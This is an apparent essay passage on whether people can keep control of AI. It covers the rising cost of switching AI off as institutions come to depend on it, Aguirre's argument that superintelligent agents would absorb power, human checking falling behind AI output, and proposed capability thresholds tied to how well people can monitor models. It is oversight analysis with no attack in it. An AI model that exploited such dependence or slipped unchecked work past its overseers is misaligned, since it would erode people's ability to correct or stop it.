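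Suppose a hospital uses AI only to draft letters and would lose $100,000 by turning it off for a week. If a dangerous AI would cost the hospital $10 million, a suspicion of just over 1% justifies turning it off. Now suppose the hospital lets the AI run admissions and dismisses the staff who used to do it. If a week without AI then costs $5 million, the managers have to be more than 50% sure. The switch works as well as before, but they have much less reason to use it. (An AI with more authority can also do more damage, which would lower the threshold again, though not necessarily by enough.)

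Such dependence can last for decades. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious harm from failing to modernise, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that institutions adopt new technology slowly. The same obstacles would also make AI slow to remove once institutions had built it in, because they would have to replace it while keeping their services running.

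A country can give up a technology it depends on if the danger is plain enough. Nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 all of them were offline. Japan got by because it had other power stations that could burn imported gas, oil and coal, though the fuel was expensive, and because people used less electricity. But a government that had replaced its tax officials with AI would have no spare officials to call on, and there might never be a warning about AI as clear as a nuclear accident.

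AI companies have made commitments that would make stopping expensive. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), which cites a count by Bloomberg. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. A company must pay rent even on an idle data centre, so a long pause would cut its income while most of its bills continued.

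OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and did not restart a larger run until 28 August. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios noted that neither company was stopping and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

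Even milder precautions can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival that skipped it could do the same work with about a sixth fewer chips. A company that takes such precautions alone therefore risks losing business to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for rules that bind everyone. OpenAI says it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

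### Whether people who use AI keep pace with it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up with AI because they can use it as a tool. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in his essay *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers. Both could be right at different levels of AI ability, since a tool adds to its user's power only while the user can direct it.

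To direct AI, people have to be able to judge its work, and the amount of work is growing quickly. Suppose a company's staff can check everything their AI produces today. If its output doubles every year and better tools let the staff check 50% more every year, the share they can check after five years is

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{2}\right)^5\approx 0.24$$

The staff would be more than seven times as productive as when they started, and three-quarters of the AI's work would still go unchecked.

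Checking a proof by computer takes almost no effort, so a mathematician can rely on a theorem she could not have proved herself. No program can verify advice on whether to go to war. Officials could ask another AI to review the advice, which would let checking keep up with the amount of advice AI produces, but they would then depend on the AI reviewer.

People don't have to understand every detail to stay in charge. A minister rarely knows as much about tax law as her officials, but she can control them because she can get a second opinion and replace anyone who misleads her. She could control an AI in the same way if she had independent advice of similar quality and could manage without the AI for a while.

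People also have unequal access to AI. A laboratory's researchers can use models that no regulator has seen. If regulators have to rely on last year's model, the researchers might keep pace with AI while those supervising them fall behind.

OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). The limits would rise as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety improves, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor the model.

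The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, among other measures, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it describes only the model, and the limits depend on how the model compares with people. A more direct test would measure how many of a new model's deliberate mistakes a team of people could catch with the help of the best AI they already trust.
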